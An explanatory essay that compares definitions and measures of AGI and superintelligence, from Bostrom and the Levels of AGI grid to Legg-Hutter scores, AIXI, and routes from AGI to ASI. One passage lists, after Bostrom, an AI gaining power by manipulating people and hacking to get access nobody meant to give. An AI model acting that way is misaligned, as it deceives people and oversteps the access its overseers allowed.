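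François Chollet, an AI researcher who later created the ARC-AGI tests, made a related argument in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He argued that every intelligence is specialised for a particular body and environment, just as an octopus's intelligence is specialised for being an octopus. He also argued that most of what makes modern people capable lies outside their brains, in language, books, tools and institutions, so a better brain on its own would not achieve much. His *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. By that definition, a machine could outperform everyone after a vast amount of practice without being very intelligent.

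Kelly is probably right that intelligence has many dimensions, but one mind could still exceed another. If one athlete runs faster, jumps higher and lifts more than another, we can compare them without a formula for combining the three results. Bostrom's 2014 definition likewise compares minds domain by domain. He sees little use in a single number, and remarks that learning that an AI had an IQ of 6,455 would give no idea of what it could do. Some researchers have proposed a formal single scale, such as the Legg-Hutter score, but his definition doesn't depend on one.

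Kelly's objection does pose a problem for Bostrom's definition when a system's abilities are uneven. If a machine beats the best humans in 80 domains and loses in 20, whether it qualifies as superintelligent depends on how much each domain counts, which "virtually all" doesn't specify. The objection also weakens the idea of quality superintelligence. Ranking two minds domain by domain can show which is ahead, but not whether the gap between them is as large as the one between humans and chimpanzees.

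The best reply to Chollet's argument about civilisation is that a machine can use the same books and tools. The fair comparison is between a person and a machine that both have access to them, and his argument doesn't imply that the person would do better. His definition of intelligence as learning efficiency is harder to dismiss, even for someone who cares about what a machine could do tomorrow and not how it learned to do it. The domains of interest include research on new problems, where nobody has a vast stock of examples to practise on, and a machine that learned slowly might do badly.

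### Power instead of intelligence

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, proposed in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the debate should be about power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They argued that ancient and modern humans hardly differ biologically, but knowledge and tools have given modern humans enough power to alter the climate. In that sense, modern humans are already superintelligent compared with ancient ones. They see AI as another tool that adds to human power, so they think advanced AI should be compared with people who have AI of their own. They also argued that AI needs access and authority to do much, and that people can withhold both.

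They also doubted that AI could far exceed human performance in many real tasks, although it can in chess. Election forecasting may leave little room for improvement because chance limits how accurate anyone can be, and they predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better at it than trained people, especially those working in teams.

This criticism only partly applies to the definition, which doesn't claim that ability brings power. Bostrom argues for that link separately, by listing six kinds of task at which a superintelligence would excel: improving its own intelligence, planning strategy, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology and earning money. Hacking and manipulation are ways of getting access that nobody meant to give. People may also hand over authority willingly, because a system that needs permission at every step is slower and less useful. Bostrom does agree with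 Narayanan and Kapoor that power depends on how a system's abilities compare with those of its rivals.

Comparing AI with people who have AI is useful as long as the people contribute something. Strong chess players working with a program could once beat programs playing alone, but programs are now so strong that a human partner adds little. Whether the same happens in other fields depends on how far it is possible to exceed human performance. The argument from chance is convincing for predicting elections but much less so for proving theorems or designing drugs, where chance doesn't limit performance to just above what people can already do.

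### Whether speed and numbers are enough

Like Deep Fritz, System A does not meet Bostrom's definition because it is superhuman in only one field. Bostrom allows narrower labels such as "engineering superintelligence" if the restriction is explicit, so one could call AlphaGo a Go superintelligence.

System B, a leading general model of late 2026, is also not a superintelligence by his definition. The phrase "virtually all" leaves room for a few odd weaknesses, but the model's trouble with long projects affects too many domains of economic and strategic importance. It does some tasks, such as translating a large code base, far faster than people can, but a speed superintelligence would have to be able to do everything a human intellect can do.

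System C, the million human-level copies, has no advantage in quality, so it can qualify only through speed or numbers. It is too slow to be a speed superintelligence, because each copy runs ten times faster than a person, which is one order of magnitude, and the definition requires several.

System C's ten million person-years of work a year is like adding ten million people to a world of about eight billion. That is an increase of roughly 0.1%, and Bostrom says that even 50% would not be enough for superintelligence. The copies would have some advantages over ten million ordinary people. They could share a single goal, which would avoid much of the friction in human organisations, and some kinds of AI could regularly pool their memories so that every copy knew what any of them had learned. But if each copy is only as able as a median adult, System C looks more like an exceptionally well-run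 organisation than a superintelligence.

The result changes if the copies are of an Einstein. System C would then have a million Einsteins, each working ten times faster, while MegaEarth has 700,000 people of that caliber. MegaEarth would still have more variety, since a million copies of one mind are likely to share its blind spots, and it would also have an enormous number of slightly lesser talents. But this version of System C could plausibly outperform the present scientific community by a wide margin, and it would count as a collective superintelligence if it did as well across many other general domains. Speed and numbers can therefore be enough, without any mind better than the best human one, if the work can be divided into parts. If it can't, the extra copies add little, and the tenfold speed shortens thirty years of thought to three. If solving the problem requires understanding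 that no human mind can reach, the copies would first have to build a mind that can.

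## The Levels of AGI scale: superintelligence and AGI on one grid

Bostrom's definition doesn't specify how many domains a superintelligence must master or how far it must surpass people in each. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) makes these the two axes of a grid. The team, all at Google DeepMind, modeled it on the standard levels of driving automation because those levels gave engineers and regulators a common way to discuss progress in self-driving cars.

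### Performance on one axis, breadth on the other

The grid's rows measure performance, meaning how well a system does a task compared with people. Its columns measure generality, meaning the range of tasks on which a system performs that well. The examples, mostly from 2023, come from the paper, which describes their placement as approximate.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems | General systems |
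|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Online marketplaces where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | Emerging AGI (ChatGPT in 2023) |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | Competent AGI |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | Expert AGI |
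| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | Exceptional AGI |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | Artificial superintelligence (ASI) |

Older summaries call level 4 "Virtuoso" instead of "Exceptional". AGI takes up four cells of the grid and ASI sits directly above them, so ASI is the top level of general ability and not a different kind of thing. "AGI" alone could mean a chatbot from 2023 or a system that outdoes 99% of skilled people at most tasks. Morris and colleagues place Agüera y Arcas's view that chatbots already qualify as AGI at Emerging, most of the definitions about ordinary cognitive tasks at Competent, and OpenAI's charter, as the best fit, at Exceptional. METR uses "AGI" for AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including projects that take months, which is roughly level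 3.

The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of people who are fluent and literate in English. This makes Competent AGI harder to reach than AGI as Genewein and colleagues define it, because they compare the system with the median human.

The top row requires only that a system beat the best person at every task, so a margin of one per cent would be enough to make it ASI, whereas Bostrom's superintelligence has to exceed people greatly. The grid also compares the system with one person at a time, while Genewein and colleagues compare it with large groups of experts. According to the paper, a superhuman system might also have skills no human has, such as reading thoughts from brain signals or communicating with animals, but the top row doesn't require them.

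Autonomy has a separate scale, which runs from AI as a tool to AI as an independent agent. A system that only responds when someone asks it a question could therefore count as AGI on the grid, but it would not meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires AGI to be highly autonomous.

Generality is the weaker axis because it has only two columns. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose five levels of generality instead, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports their complaint that the grid treats breadth as binary. At the top of the scale, the grid has no cell for what Bostrom would call an engineering superintelligence, which is much broader than AlphaFold and much narrower than ASI.

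### How many tasks are enough

A system earns a level by meeting its standard on "most" tasks, a share that Morris and colleagues decline to put a number on. Elsewhere, they write that passing the majority of a future benchmark would be enough for practical purposes, but they also expect the required share to be very high, though probably below 100%, since people's abilities are uneven too.

A system's level on the grid depends heavily on how many tasks it must do at that level's standard. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and a system does all of them at least as well as an unskilled person. It reaches the Competent standard on 97 tasks, Expert on 90, Exceptional on 75 and Superhuman on 55. The system would rate as Superhuman if a level required 50 tasks, but only as Competent if it required 95.

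| Share of tasks required | The system's rating |
|---|---|
| More than half | ASI |
| 75% | Exceptional AGI |
| 90% | Expert AGI |
| 95% | Competent AGI |
| 100% | Emerging AGI |

The pass mark determines whether a given machine counts as a superintelligence or ranks at the same level as the chatbots of 2023. The choice of tasks also matters, because a benchmark with more mathematics and less social judgement would raise the ratings of most current models.

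"Levels of AGI" describes what a benchmark for its scale should include but doesn't provide one. Testers would keep extending the benchmark, which would include open-ended tasks and tests of whether a system can learn new skills and asks for help when it needs it. A critic could fairly easily refute a claim that a system had reached some level by finding things that people can typically do and the system can't. Confirming the claim would take longer, because testers would have to keep looking for failures until the only ones left were too odd to matter.

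*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) is a step towards such a benchmark. The paper, also from Google DeepMind, shares three authors with the grid. It divides cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and proposes giving the same unpublished tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The resulting profile shows what percentage of the sample the system outperforms on each faculty. Good tests are still scarce for learning, attention, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking).

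A sample of ordinary adults is a reasonable benchmark for AGI but a poor one for ASI. If a system beats all of 1,000 randomly chosen adults, it is probably near the 99.9th percentile. The top 0.1% of the world's eight billion people is still about eight million people, and the sample may include none of them. Burnell and colleagues therefore want further scrutiny before anyone draws conclusions from a profile at the 99th percentile. In practice, testing a system against every human means finding the best specialists in each field, as the organisers of chess and Go matches did.

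### A floor with spikes above it

The 2023 paper already recognised that a system could be Competent at short essays and only Emerging at mathematics. Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness, and it is the main subject of *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, by Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026). (The second author is Dan Altman of Google DeepMind, not Sam Altman of OpenAI.) The 2026 paper keeps the levels but interprets them as a floor of general ability with spikes above it. In the 100-task example, this interpretation favours the lower rows of the table, because 55 superhuman results cannot make up for a low floor. It doesn't quite settle the pass mark, because the paper also allows for "valleys" of lower performance without specifying how many a system may have.

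The paper also proposes a jaggedness index to measure how uneven a model's abilities are. It uses the model's z-score on each task, which is the number of standard deviations by which the model scores above or below the human average. The standard deviation here measures how widely people's scores on that task spread. The index is the standard deviation of the model's z-scores across all tasks, so it is zero if the model has the same z-score on every task, whether that score is high or low.

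The authors illustrate the method with two Google models and two tests, the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1.

| Model | Mathematics | Visual puzzles | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

If human scores follow a bell curve, Gemini 2.5 Pro was around the 98th percentile in mathematics and the 15th in visual puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro was just below the 99th in mathematics and around the 68th in visual puzzles. On these two tests, the visual puzzle rating rose from Emerging to Competent in one generation of models, while the mathematics rating stayed at Expert. Two tests are far too few for a real rating, and the human mathematics scores come from competition entrants, a much stronger comparison group.

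The example also shows why this kind of measurement stops being useful near superintelligence. A perfect score on the visual puzzles is only about 1.6 standard deviations above the human average, and a perfect 15 on the AIME is 2.5 above it, so neither test could show that a model is better than every human. A harder test wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the method caps z-scores (at 3 in this example) to stop extreme results from dominating the index. A model slightly better than nearly everyone and a model that solved problems no human could solve would both get a 3.

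Morris and colleagues argue that a system with strong abilities in the right areas could transform parts of society long before its weakest abilities reached the AGI level. They also hypothesize, without testing it, that systems with uneven abilities will tend to complement human workers, who can fill in the gaps, whereas one with more even abilities might replace them quickly once it became cheap enough. They leave open the possibility that unevenness is temporary and that a superintelligence would learn to overcome its weaknesses.

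### A score out of 100 for AGI

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) fixes the comparison group in advance by defining AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, it uses ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from more than a century of test results. Each broad ability is worth 10 points, divided among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for instance, has four points for working out a rule from examples, two for deduction, two for understanding what other people believe, one for planning and one for adapting to unstated rules.

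| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

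The total more than doubled in two years, but nearly all of the gain came from five abilities. GPT-5 still scored zero on storing new memories because it could not retain what it learned from one session to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead, since a system could score 90 and still have severe amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes replacing the average with a measure of how coherent the profile is. GPT-5's total would be zero if the scores were multiplied instead of added, which would make sense if all ten abilities are essential.

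No model from late 2026 has an official score. The project's website lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still uses the 2025 figures. The project team expected no system to reach 100% within a year of publication. Anyone can grade a newer model by hand from the published task descriptions, but two graders may reach different totals.

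A score of 100% would mean AGI by this definition, but it would not be evidence of ASI. GPT-5 already gets all 10 points for mathematics, which the test covers only up to calculus, and a model that proved an important new theorem every day would get the same 10. The scale stops at the level of one highly proficient person, so it doesn't measure how far a system exceeds that level. Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence separately, in Bostrom's words. A system could even be superhuman in very important areas and still score well below 100%, because strength in mathematics cannot make up for points lost in memory.

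### Where the three systems fall

A program that is superhuman in one field belongs in the narrow column. The grid puts AlphaFold at level 5 and AlphaGo at level 4, which seems too low for AlphaGo, since no human can match it at Go.

System B, a leading general model of late 2026, is harder to place on the grid. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard software and 99.9% with the adapter. These scores are not percentiles, so a tester would need to compare them with skilled people's results to assign a level. The tester would also have to choose which score to use.

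Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system with its built-in tools, although they admit that this resembles calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator. The grid supports their approach, because it rates what a system can do regardless of how. Hendrycks and colleagues are more suspicious of workarounds, which they call "capability contortions". Their main example is feeding a model huge amounts of text in place of a long-term memory, which they say becomes expensive and fails on work that takes days or weeks. I'd use the higher score to predict what a customer with the adapter can get done, and the lower one to judge whether the model can manage without outside help.

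Models also have different weaknesses. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* compared the two models' logs with a written strategy for each game, and found some kinds of failure in both models and others in only one. Newer models have since done far better on ARC-AGI-3, but the finding is a reason not to treat "frontier AI" as a single system with one set of strengths and weaknesses.

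Outside games, System B is strong at coding but still struggles with long projects. If "most tasks" means a bare majority, System B is plausibly a Competent AGI, and perhaps higher. If the level is a minimum that a system must meet across tasks, its rating depends on long projects and on learning new skills, which the grid explicitly includes among a general system's tasks. System B may then still be rated Emerging, although that is an odd label for a system that can outperform specialists. To count as ASI, System B would have to beat the best person at nearly everything, and these results don't come close to showing that.

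A single copy in System C, the million fast human-level copies, is a Competent AGI if it matches the median skilled adult across most tasks. Working ten times faster doesn't clearly raise its level, because the grid has no row for speed. Hendrycks and colleagues award points for speed, but only up to the human standard. The whole group would beat any individual at work that can be divided up, so it would count as superhuman at many tasks if the testers treated it as one system.

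### Claims that AGI or superintelligence is already here

In *Superintelligence is already here, today*, published on Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith argues that AI is already superintelligent because language models supplied the last missing piece of a superhuman mind. Computers already had vast memories and calculated very fast. In his view, once they could also handle language and concepts about as well as people, they could read an entire scientific literature in minutes and be experts in every subject at once. Smith accepts that AI is worse than people at some things, but points out that people are also worse than some animals at some things. Chimpanzees have better working memory and rabbits hear better, yet nobody concludes that humans aren't intelligent.

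Smith's argument combines breadth on one set of tasks with superhuman performance on another. On the grid, that is a lower level of AGI with superhuman performance on a subset of tasks. It amounts to ASI only if the pass mark is low, as in the first row of the 100-task example. The comparison with chimpanzees is a better argument than the one from reading speed, because it gives a reason to doubt that counting tasks is sensible at all. Humans dominate other animals because they are better at the tasks that bring control, and a few such tasks could matter more than fifty others.

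But this argument doesn't show that today's AI has the abilities that matter. Smith bets that AI could take control of the planet if it had permanent autonomy, long-term memory, capable robots and a fully automated supply chain for making more AI. GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory. So by his own account current AI still lacks important things, and "already superintelligent" describes its strengths much better than its overall ability.

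Claims that AGI has arrived depend on the pass mark too:

- Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI claims that GPT-4 and two of its successors were already a form of AGI, according to Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*. GPT-4 is Emerging AGI on the grid and scored 27 out of 100 with Hendrycks and colleagues.
- Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, suggested that some models had reached a kind of AGI because Claude's coding compared with that of the company's best engineers. That would be a very high level in one field.
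- Jensen Huang of Nvidia gave no test with his announcement, and his earlier standard, the billion-dollar app, is only one task.
- Greg Brockman of OpenAI set no pass mark for his "AGI era" either.
- Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* applies criteria that the consultancy wrote down in August 2025: the software must teach itself new skills, collaborate and build tools. These are clearer than most, but they don't specify how well the software must do any of this compared with people.

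Fletcher and Khan point out that companies' definitions also serve their business interests, and a legal claim can depend on a definition too. That is a good reason to ask what test an announcement relies on before accepting it. The announcements may still be true, and Brockman and Huang would both be right if they meant level 1.

The policy researcher Helen Toner says this disagreement has grown because AI's abilities are uneven. If AI had progressed smoothly, from the level of a schoolchild to that of a graduate, a system would have met all the definitions of AGI at about the same time. Instead, years may pass between AI meeting the first definition and meeting the last. Serious people declared AGI achieved in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still expected it to take a decade or more.

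### How much time could separate AGI from ASI

Uneven abilities also affect the distance between AGI and ASI. On the floor interpretation, a system becomes an AGI when it reaches the human standard on its weakest required task. Its stronger abilities passed that standard earlier and have had time to improve further, so the first AGI would probably be superhuman at many things from the start.

Suppose ten tasks are required, and AI reaches the AGI standard on one more task each year from year 0 to year 9. AGI arrives in year 9. If every task takes two more years to get from that standard to better than any human, eight of the ten are superhuman when AGI arrives, and ASI arrives in year 11. If every task takes twenty more years, none of them is superhuman when AGI arrives, and ASI arrives in year 29.

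More generally, let *t* be the date when AI reaches the AGI standard on a task, and *d* the extra time it needs to beat every human at that task. AGI arrives at the largest *t*, and ASI arrives at the largest *t* + *d*. The gap between them is therefore at least the *d* of the last task to reach the AGI standard, and at most the largest *d* of any task. Being far ahead on other tasks doesn't shorten the gap unless those strengths help developers improve AI on the tasks where it is weak.

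Nobody knows *d* for the tasks on which AI is now weakest. Gemini's visual reasoning rose from the 15th percentile to the 68th in one generation, which suggests that a weak ability can improve a lot in that time, but the 68th percentile is still well below the best person alive. Smith suggests that some values of *d* could be infinite because humans may already be close to the best possible performance at things like choosing a restaurant or recommending a film. A single task with an infinite *d* would rule out ASI forever if ASI must beat every human at every task, but if it may miss one task in ten, the system in the two-year example would still qualify as ASI by year 11.

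## Google DeepMind's 2026 definition: a system that outperforms large groups of experts

Genewein and colleagues, who published *From AGI to ASI* in June 2026 and have since revised it, set a higher bar for ASI than the Levels of AGI grid does. They define AGI as a system that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks, while an ASI must outperform large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. They set the bar this high partly to avoid having to decide whether an AI that can run as millions of instances at once is one mind or many. A system that outperforms a large organisation is well above human level in either case.

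### Tens of thousands of experts with 2010 technology

The comparison is a thought experiment in which tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts spend ten years on a single problem, using only the technology, textbooks and other knowledge available in 2010. An ASI must reliably outperform such groups. Each group is about the size of a specialised research field or a large corporation. A group of 30,000 would put in 300,000 years of work.

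The definition compares the system with the best the group could do. If a task goes better with fewer people, the system must outperform the best individual or a team of the ideal size. Writing a better novel than a committee of 30,000 people, for example, would not meet this standard.

The 2010 date matters because people with better tools can do more, so a standard based on human performance would keep rising as technology improved. If people had unlimited technology, no system could ever meet the standard, because they could build an ASI and have it solve the problem. Genewein and colleagues judge that ten years with 2010 technology would not be enough to build one.

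However, fixing the date at 2010 lets the AI use newer tools than the human group has, so part of its lead could come from faster computers and later research. A present-day company whose staff use AI might also beat the 2010 group at many problems. Passing the threshold therefore wouldn't show that an AI could beat people who have AI of their own, which is the comparison Narayanan and Kapoor prefer.

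The definition also doesn't specify whether a system must find a better answer than the group or could find an equally good one sooner. If speed counts, requiring the system to be ten times faster seems reasonable. But some work can't be sped up, such as a study that follows patients for ten years. In that case, the AI could outperform the group only by designing a better study.

Another possible test would count an AI as superintelligent once human colleagues could no longer improve its results. This avoids the hypothetical group and the arbitrary date, but it mostly measures whether people can still contribute, rather than how capable the AI is. A pocket calculator would pass for arithmetic, since people can't improve its answers by helping, but it is not superintelligent. An AI far more capable than any research field might still fail because it did slightly better with a few people to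 run its laboratory.

The paper's definitions of AGI and ASI leave a wide gap between them. A system that only matched human experts across a broad range of tasks would exceed the paper's AGI but fall short of its ASI. Genewein and colleagues accept that such a system would arguably be a form of superintelligence, but they don't give it a separate name. METR's version of AGI, which automates most non-physical work at an expert level, falls in this gap.

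The paper acknowledges that a benchmark based on this test would be completely impractical. It also warns that people might not recognise an ASI, because on mundane tasks it would look much like a less capable system. To see the difference, they would have to give it abstract, open-ended problems.

### The Legg-Hutter score

The informal definitions draw on a mathematical one that treats intelligence as a continuous quantity, so the 2026 paper can place ASI far above AGI without fixing an exact boundary for either. The measure comes from *Universal Intelligence* (2007) by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who are also among the 2026 paper's fourteen authors. *Universal Intelligence* starts from the idea that intelligence measures an agent's ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

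An agent is anything that chooses actions. An environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will notice after several rounds and change the guess.

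The score adds up how well an agent does in every environment that a computer program could produce:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

Here π is the agent, and V(π, μ) is the total reward it can expect in environment μ, scaled to be at most 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) explains that the weights have to be unequal because there are infinitely many environments, with no limit on their complexity. Giving simple environments more weight also encourages agents to follow Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, according to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

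Suppose there were only three environments: noughts and crosses, Go, and the coin game with coins so biased that both land heads nine times in ten. A generalist learns the coins' bias and plays noughts and crosses well, but is poor at Go. A specialist is excellent at both board games, but always guesses one head in the coin game. The program lengths below are invented, and real ones would be much longer.

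| Environment | Shortest program | Weight | Generalist's reward | Specialist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased coins | 1 bit | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Noughts and crosses | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Go | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Weighted score | | | 0.65 | 0.31 |

An unweighted average would put the specialist ahead, 0.67 to 0.60. The weights reverse the order because perfect play at Go earns only 1/32 of a point. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) notes that the simplest problems get very high weight, and reports a recurring complaint that the weights don't reflect actual difficulty. Go, for example, has short rules but is very hard to play well.

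A more serious problem is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which Go took one bit and the coin game took five. The specialist would then score 0.73 and the generalist 0.28, although neither had changed. For this reason, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) concluded that the Legg-Hutter score, which Hutter helped to invent, is "entirely subjective".

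The choice of language matters much less for pure prediction. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that changing the language alters the number of errors by at most a constant. New data keep correcting a predictor's strange initial expectations, whereas an agent may never try the action that would prove its expectations wrong. One proposed remedy, which *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) attributes to Legg and Hutter, is to define program length on the simplest universal computer, the one with the fewest internal states. This makes the choice less arbitrary but doesn't eliminate it. Another is to require that the chosen language translate easily into some reference language, but that leaves the same problem of choosing the reference language.

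### AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score

Hutter also devised AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible Legg-Hutter score. AIXI starts by treating every computable environment as a hypothesis about which environment it is in, and gives simpler hypotheses higher probabilities. After each observation, it updates those probabilities by Bayes's rule, so hypotheses that predicted badly become less probable. It then takes the first action of the plan with the highest expected reward across all the hypotheses. AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore, because it tries unfamiliar actions whenever the information is likely to bring enough reward later.

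AIXI is the best agent on average, but not in every environment. A program built only for Go could beat it at Go, at least until AIXI had learned enough about the game. AIXI also starts untrained, so Genewein and colleagues say the fair comparison is with a language model's architecture and training method, not with the finished model.

No computer can run AIXI, or even calculate a Legg-Hutter score exactly. Both depend on Kolmogorov complexity, and *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) traces the difficulty to the halting problem, which is that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. One workaround favours environments that a computer can produce quickly over those with short descriptions. This makes approximation possible in principle, but the 2026 paper describes such versions as impractical. Simple brute-force approximations need rapidly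 growing computing power to make steady gains in intelligence.

AIXI therefore marks the top of the scale. Nobody can calculate the score of a median adult or of 30,000 experts, so we can't use the theory to work out how far below AIXI either one falls. The theory does support treating AGI and ASI as two regions on one continuous scale.

Another objection is that the score averages over all computable worlds, while people live in only one. Most of those worlds have no bearing on medicine or engineering, so an agent could score higher in many of them without becoming more useful in ours. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest counting only tasks of present or future human interest. Applying that restriction strictly would invalidate many of AIXI's optimality guarantees. A softer version would give such tasks more weight, but someone would have to choose the weights. The objection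 hardly affects their ASI threshold, which already concerns tasks of human interest and compares the system with human experts. It is a much bigger problem for anyone who assumes that an AI with a higher Legg-Hutter score would have more power in the real world.

### Advantages that grow with computing power

Genewein and colleagues doubt that AI would stop improving near the human level, largely because digital minds have advantages that grow with computing power. Developers have an AI's complete code and can save its exact state, so they can pause it, move it to better hardware or run it faster. The main advantages are:

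- Copying. A copy starts with everything the original has learned. Training another human specialist takes years, but starting another instance only requires a free computer.
- Speed. More computing power can make one line of reasoning run faster, or let an AI follow many at once. Language models can already take in several books in seconds.
- Memory. Current models have memorised large parts of the internet, and their working memory can grow with the hardware.
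- Shared learning. Instances can store and exchange their experiences. Identical ones can even share the adjustments that learning makes to their internal settings, which is rather like a surgeon passing on a skill without having to teach it.

People also benefit from faster computers, but they still read the results at human speed, so more computing power tends to widen the gap between AI systems and people.

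Sharing experience has limits, however, because a record of someone else's actions may not contain enough information about cause and effect to teach an AI how to act. The paper also discusses N. Lawrence's argument that slow communication has been good for human thought. People can take in and express very little compared with what their brains process, so they have to compress the world into concepts. A machine that can exchange enormous amounts of raw data has less need to form concepts and may never learn to. Current models seem able to reason with human concepts, at least to some degree, but they learned those concepts from people.

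### Limits on any ASI

Even an ASI could not send a signal faster than light, and erasing information would always take some energy. Physics also limits how fast a computer can run and how much information a finite space can hold. Practical systems may stay far from these limits, so they probably matter less than the wait for experimental results, which Bostrom's fast minds would also face. Simulation could avoid only some of this waiting, because nobody can simulate living organisms, economies or the weather precisely enough to replace every experiment.

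An ASI would also be limited by missing information, because it would have only the measurements already taken, at finite precision. If two explanations fit all of them equally well, greater intelligence could help it design an experiment to distinguish them, but it couldn't tell which was right before the experiment was run.

Some problems are also too large to solve exactly. To play provably perfect chess, a computer would have to search a tree of possible games too vast for even an ASI to finish. Some questions in logic have no general method of solution, however powerful the computer.

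These limits are real, but we can infer little from them about particular achievements. Chess programs play far better than people without anything close to a complete search, because good approximations are enough. To show that an ASI could not cure ageing, for example, someone would have to show that every adequate approximate solution is also out of reach, and current theory is much less useful for showing that. Genewein and colleagues therefore conclude only that an ASI would not be all-powerful, and leave open whether it could cure ageing or restore the climate.

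### Four routes from AGI to ASI

The paper describes four routes, which developers could follow at the same time.

The most familiar is scaling: training larger models on more data with more computing power. Its best-known obstacle is the "data wall": models need new text faster than people write it, and by one estimate, high-quality text will run out later this decade. Training a model carelessly on its own output can make it worse. The main counterargument is that developers can use computing power to produce good new data. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned by playing against itself. It searched for better moves than its neural network would have chosen alone, then trained the network on them. This worked because the rules of the game determine who won, but much intellectual work has no such clear result.

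Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*, argue that the real shortage is of outside evidence about whether an AI's output is correct, such as a payment that clears or a shipment that arrives. They recommend getting this evidence from commercial supply platforms. Both work at Alibaba, which runs such platforms, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but AlphaZero's success does suggest that reliable feedback matters. They also calculate that an AI agent with a 90% chance of success at each step would complete a six-step purchase only 53% of the time. At 80% a step, it would succeed 26% of the time. These figures assume that the agent never retries. Compounding errors are most serious when the agent doesn't notice them. If it noticed every failure and tried once more with the same odds, its 90% success rate would rise to 99% a step and 94% for the whole purchase.

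New methods could also lead to ASI. Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that even AGI will require more than the present approach, in which a model's settings stay fixed after training. Researchers are already trying to extend this approach so models keep learning during use. More radical changes, such as brain-like hardware, are nearly impossible to forecast.

Current models learn from concepts that people have already formed, and may be unable to form fundamentally new ones. The authors call this the abstraction barrier, and overcoming it might require a new method. The paper describes a thought experiment in which a modern model is trained only on science from before Newton. Such a model seems very unlikely to work out general relativity without calculus or the idea of universal gravitation.

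This is a good reason for doubt, but the comparison is rather unfair to the model. No individual from before Newton could have worked out general relativity either. It took generations of people making observations and running experiments. In 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a fairer test, which is to give an AI the information Einstein had in the early 1900s and see whether it arrives at general relativity. He said AI could not yet do this. Models that learned directly from the physical world might get past the barrier, although they would have to work at the speed of experiments.

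Groups of agents could make progress even if individual models stopped improving at the human level, because developers could use further gains in computing power and efficiency to run more copies. The paper estimates that effective compute has been growing tenfold a year. At that rate, developers who could run 1,000 copies at first could run 100 million after five years. The copies could work as an automated company, whose AI chief executive could talk to every employee directly instead of through layers of managers.

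Larger groups of AIs need more coordination, and identical copies lack the variety that helps human organisations. Developers could partly reproduce that variety by training copies as specialists and then duplicating the ones they need. How much a group of AIs would gain from specialisation is still unknown.

The last route is recursive improvement. AI systems could design their successors' code and chips, and also produce proofs, tools and training data for the next generation, much as people pass on knowledge in textbooks. They could also divide labour better, which would free resources for further specialisation. In the paper's human example, Einstein could not have developed general relativity if he had also had to farm, hunt or gather his own food.

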